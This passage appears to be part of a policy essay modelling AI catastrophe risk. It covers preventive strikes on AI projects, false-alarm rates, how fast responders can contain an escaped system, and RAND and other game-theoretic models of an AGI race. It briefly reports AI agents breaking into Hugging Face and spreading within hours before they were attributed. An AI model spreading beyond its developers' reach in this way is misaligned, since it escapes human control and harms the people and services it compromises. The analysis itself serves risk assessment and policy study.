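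Surveys of AI researchers give a rough idea of the danger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, put the typical median forecast of human extinction at around 5%, and use 15% for the chance of a wider range of catastrophes, including permanent loss of control. These forecasts presumably allow for attempts at containment, so they correspond to p × (1 − r) rather than p. At 5%, the benefit of prevention is between 25 and 30 whatever the value of r, which is too little to justify the strike. At 15%, the benefit is at least 75, which is enough. But the forecasts cover every AI project in the world, and bombing one project would remove only part of that danger. If it removed a tenth, the benefit would be only about 15 even at the higher forecast.

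### Acting on a false alarm

A government would normally look for evidence about a particular project before acting. Suppose 5% of projects are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 projects, the test flags 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. The dangerous share of the flagged projects is

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

Safe projects are so much more common than dangerous ones that about seven in ten flagged projects are harmless, even though the test is right about 90% of the time. Real tests could easily be less accurate. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often wrong.

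A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the dangerous share to 77%. Whether it is worth waiting for depends on how well response works. With r = 0.9, a strike after one flag has a benefit of 16, half its cost, while a strike after two flags has a benefit of 42, so the government should wait. With r = 0.1, a strike has a benefit of 135 after just one flag. Waiting would spare most of the harmless projects but miss 8 of the 40 dangerous ones, and on these numbers striking after one flag does slightly better on average.

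*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate, and compares voting rules by how likely each is to produce correct and mistaken retaliation. The voting rule also makes a large difference in this example. Suppose two governments each run their own test on the 1,000 projects. If both must agree before either strikes, they hit about 42 projects, of which 77% are dangerous. If either can act alone, they hit nearly 230, of which 21% are dangerous. MIRI's draft treaty, which lets members use force before any review, is closer to letting either act alone.

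A government would also probably use its rule more than once. If each strike has a 10% chance of starting a war, seven strikes are more likely than not to start at least one.

### Responding in time

The chance that response works depends heavily on speed. Responders have to notice the problem, work out whose system it is, get permission to act, and act. They can succeed only if

detection + attribution + authorisation + action < time the system needs to spread beyond reach.

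In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents needed only hours to spread, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise them as its own.

Suppose detection takes two days and the other steps take one day each, for a total of five days. Officials think the system is equally likely to need three days or ten to spread beyond responders' reach. If responders succeed 90% of the time when they are fast enough and never otherwise, r is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. With p = 0.05, leaving the project alone has an expected cost of 0.05 × (10 + 550) = 28.

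If responders could finish in under three days, r would rise to 0.9 and the expected cost would fall by 22.5, to 5.5. That is a larger reduction than the 14 from a preventive measure that removes half the danger, and responding faster carries much less risk of war. Authorising the shutdown in advance, which saves one day, would achieve nothing by itself in this example, because four days is still too slow to stop the fast system and the slow one could already be stopped in five. Responders can sometimes skip a step, though, as Hugging Face did by defending its servers before it knew who was attacking.

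Waiting for a second test might also mean acting too late, since a strike does little once the developer has usable weights.

### What the inequality leaves out

Many preventive measures only postpone the danger. Attacks on nuclear programmes often delayed them by months or a few years, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to hold back AI only temporarily. A delay is useful if people use it to make the system safer or prepare to contain it. Suppose safety research removes 3% of the remaining danger each month. Six months of research would then remove about 17% of it, and with the original numbers the benefit would be 0.9, too little to justify even the mild measure. Removing half the danger would take about 23 months, and a reckless developer might not do the safety research at all.

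Threats can also make a developer hurry. Suppose a measure still stops half of the dangerous projects, but haste raises the chance of escape in the others from 5% to 8%. The measure then lowers the overall chance of escape only from 5% to 4%, and its benefit is 1.1 instead of 2.75. If haste raised the chance in the remaining projects to 10%, the overall chance would stay at 5% and the measure would have no benefit.

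Improving response may have a similar side effect, since developers might take more risks if they expected someone to contain their mistakes. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, as the absence of nuclear war has done. How much this matters depends on how much response improves. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the average cost of an escape from 910 to 110, so escapes would have to become more than eight times as likely to cancel the gain. If r rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, an increase in p from 5% to just over 6% would cancel it.

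L is the hardest number to choose because extinction is irreversible. If L is a million instead of 1,000, the strike is worthwhile even when the chance of escape is about 1 in 1,600 and response works 90% of the time. By that reasoning, a government could justify bombing almost any AI company. But a nuclear war is also irreversible, so W may need to be enormous too. When both are very large, the answer depends mainly on their ratio. With the original values of p, s and r, and a 10% risk of war, losing control would have to be about 40 times as bad as the war for the strike to be worthwhile.

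Governments may also include the wrong losses in L. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If a government counted losing its lead as part of L, it could use the inequality to justify attacking a careful rival.

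### RAND's game theory of the race

So far p has been fixed, but countries partly determine it by how fast they decide to go. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this choice for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Exactly one develops AGI first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

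Suppose, again for illustration, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. Each country has a 50% chance of winning if they go at the same pace, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance. The payoffs to one country are then:

| Its choice | Shared cost | Rival keeps to normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 10 | 66 | 50 |
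| Normal pace | 20 | 60 | 24 |
| Accelerate | 20 | 56 | 40 |

Accelerating alone adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning an extra 80, so it is worth 16. If the shared loss is only 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 instead of 60. If the shared loss is 20, neither gains by accelerating while the other holds back. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would suffer the shared loss either way. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, which would let each country show that it was holding back.

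Prevention could change developers' incentives even if it stopped no one. When the shared cost is 10, a measure that cut the lone accelerator's chance of winning from 70% to below 62.5% would make mutual restraint stable. Chip controls or inspections might do this, but the break-even inequality doesn't include that benefit.

In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and progress at a normal pace brings larger benefits in the meantime. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, provided it can detect the cheating. As AGI gets closer, the benefits of ordinary progress matter less and the temptation to race ahead grows.

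Abraham and colleagues assume that the countries have equal payoffs, agree about the risks, and cannot attack each other. They also assume that two countries accelerating is no more dangerous than one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models countries that can attack each other. In its basic game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both countries to sabotage each other. Pre-emptive strikes and powerful new weapons make the situation less stable. Root finds that accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment could still lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

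### The "suicide region"

In both RAND models, a large enough shared danger could produce restraint. Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026; first version December 2025) that once a race is under way, the size of the danger does not affect when countries deploy.

Tan's two countries are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. In the starkest case, whoever deploys first gets its full value, V, and the other gets nothing. Suppose deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each country loses 1,000. Deploying first is worth

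0.8 × V − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = 0.8 × V − 210,

while letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 1,000 = −200. The expected loss of 200 is the same either way, so it cancels out, and a country deploys first whenever V is above 12.5. Yet it can expect to gain from deploying only if V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 100, for example, a country expects to lose 130 by deploying and 200 by waiting, so it deploys. A worse catastrophe raises only the upper limit, which makes the region wider.

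A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 100, so it would deploy even if AGI had no other value. For the same reason, Tan expects a limited AI disaster to change little, and possibly to speed up the race, unless it leads governments to change the rewards. The public response to the Hugging Face break-in fits this so far, since it has led to calls for a coordinated slowdown but no binding limits.

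Tan proposes two ways to change the rewards. The first is to make a developer deposit money that it would lose by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2,000, twice what each country would lose, to make the developer as cautious as the two countries' combined interests require. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit large enough to match global ruin, but expects smaller ones to help, especially against severe accidents that people would survive. The second is for the winner to share the benefits of AGI, though in this example the loser would have to receive about 49%. Monitoring would ease the pressure to race while AGI was distant, but near the end a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

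The argument assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy anyway, at the same risk. Tan defends this by saying that the race has already started, whereas Abraham and colleagues consider whether to start it. But a country is unlikely to be certain that its rival will deploy. Suppose V is 100 and the country thinks that, if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability k. Waiting then has an expected loss of 200 × k, compared with 130 for deploying, so the country should deploy only if k is above 65%. If each country would lose 2,000 in a catastrophe instead of 1,000, k would have to be above 82.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a country that has some doubt about whether its rival will deploy, and a preventive measure that increased this doubt would make both countries more cautious.

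### Holding back alone

In the RAND race model and in Tan's, a country gains nothing by holding back while its rival goes ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it can gain by pausing to make its system safe. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, but a country that pauses still has some chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more that chance is worth.

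Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both countries race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9 times, each will pause whatever the other does.

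An unequal race is harder to stop. Suppose the leading country would have an 88% chance of winning if both went at the same pace. It will pause on its own once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, but the follower will keep racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those two ratios, a cautious leader faces a reckless follower, and prevention aimed at the follower would do the most good.

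These thresholds depend on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern has been rising since 2023, citing opinion polls, international summits and new government safety institutes. Government concern can also fade. One of their examples is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.
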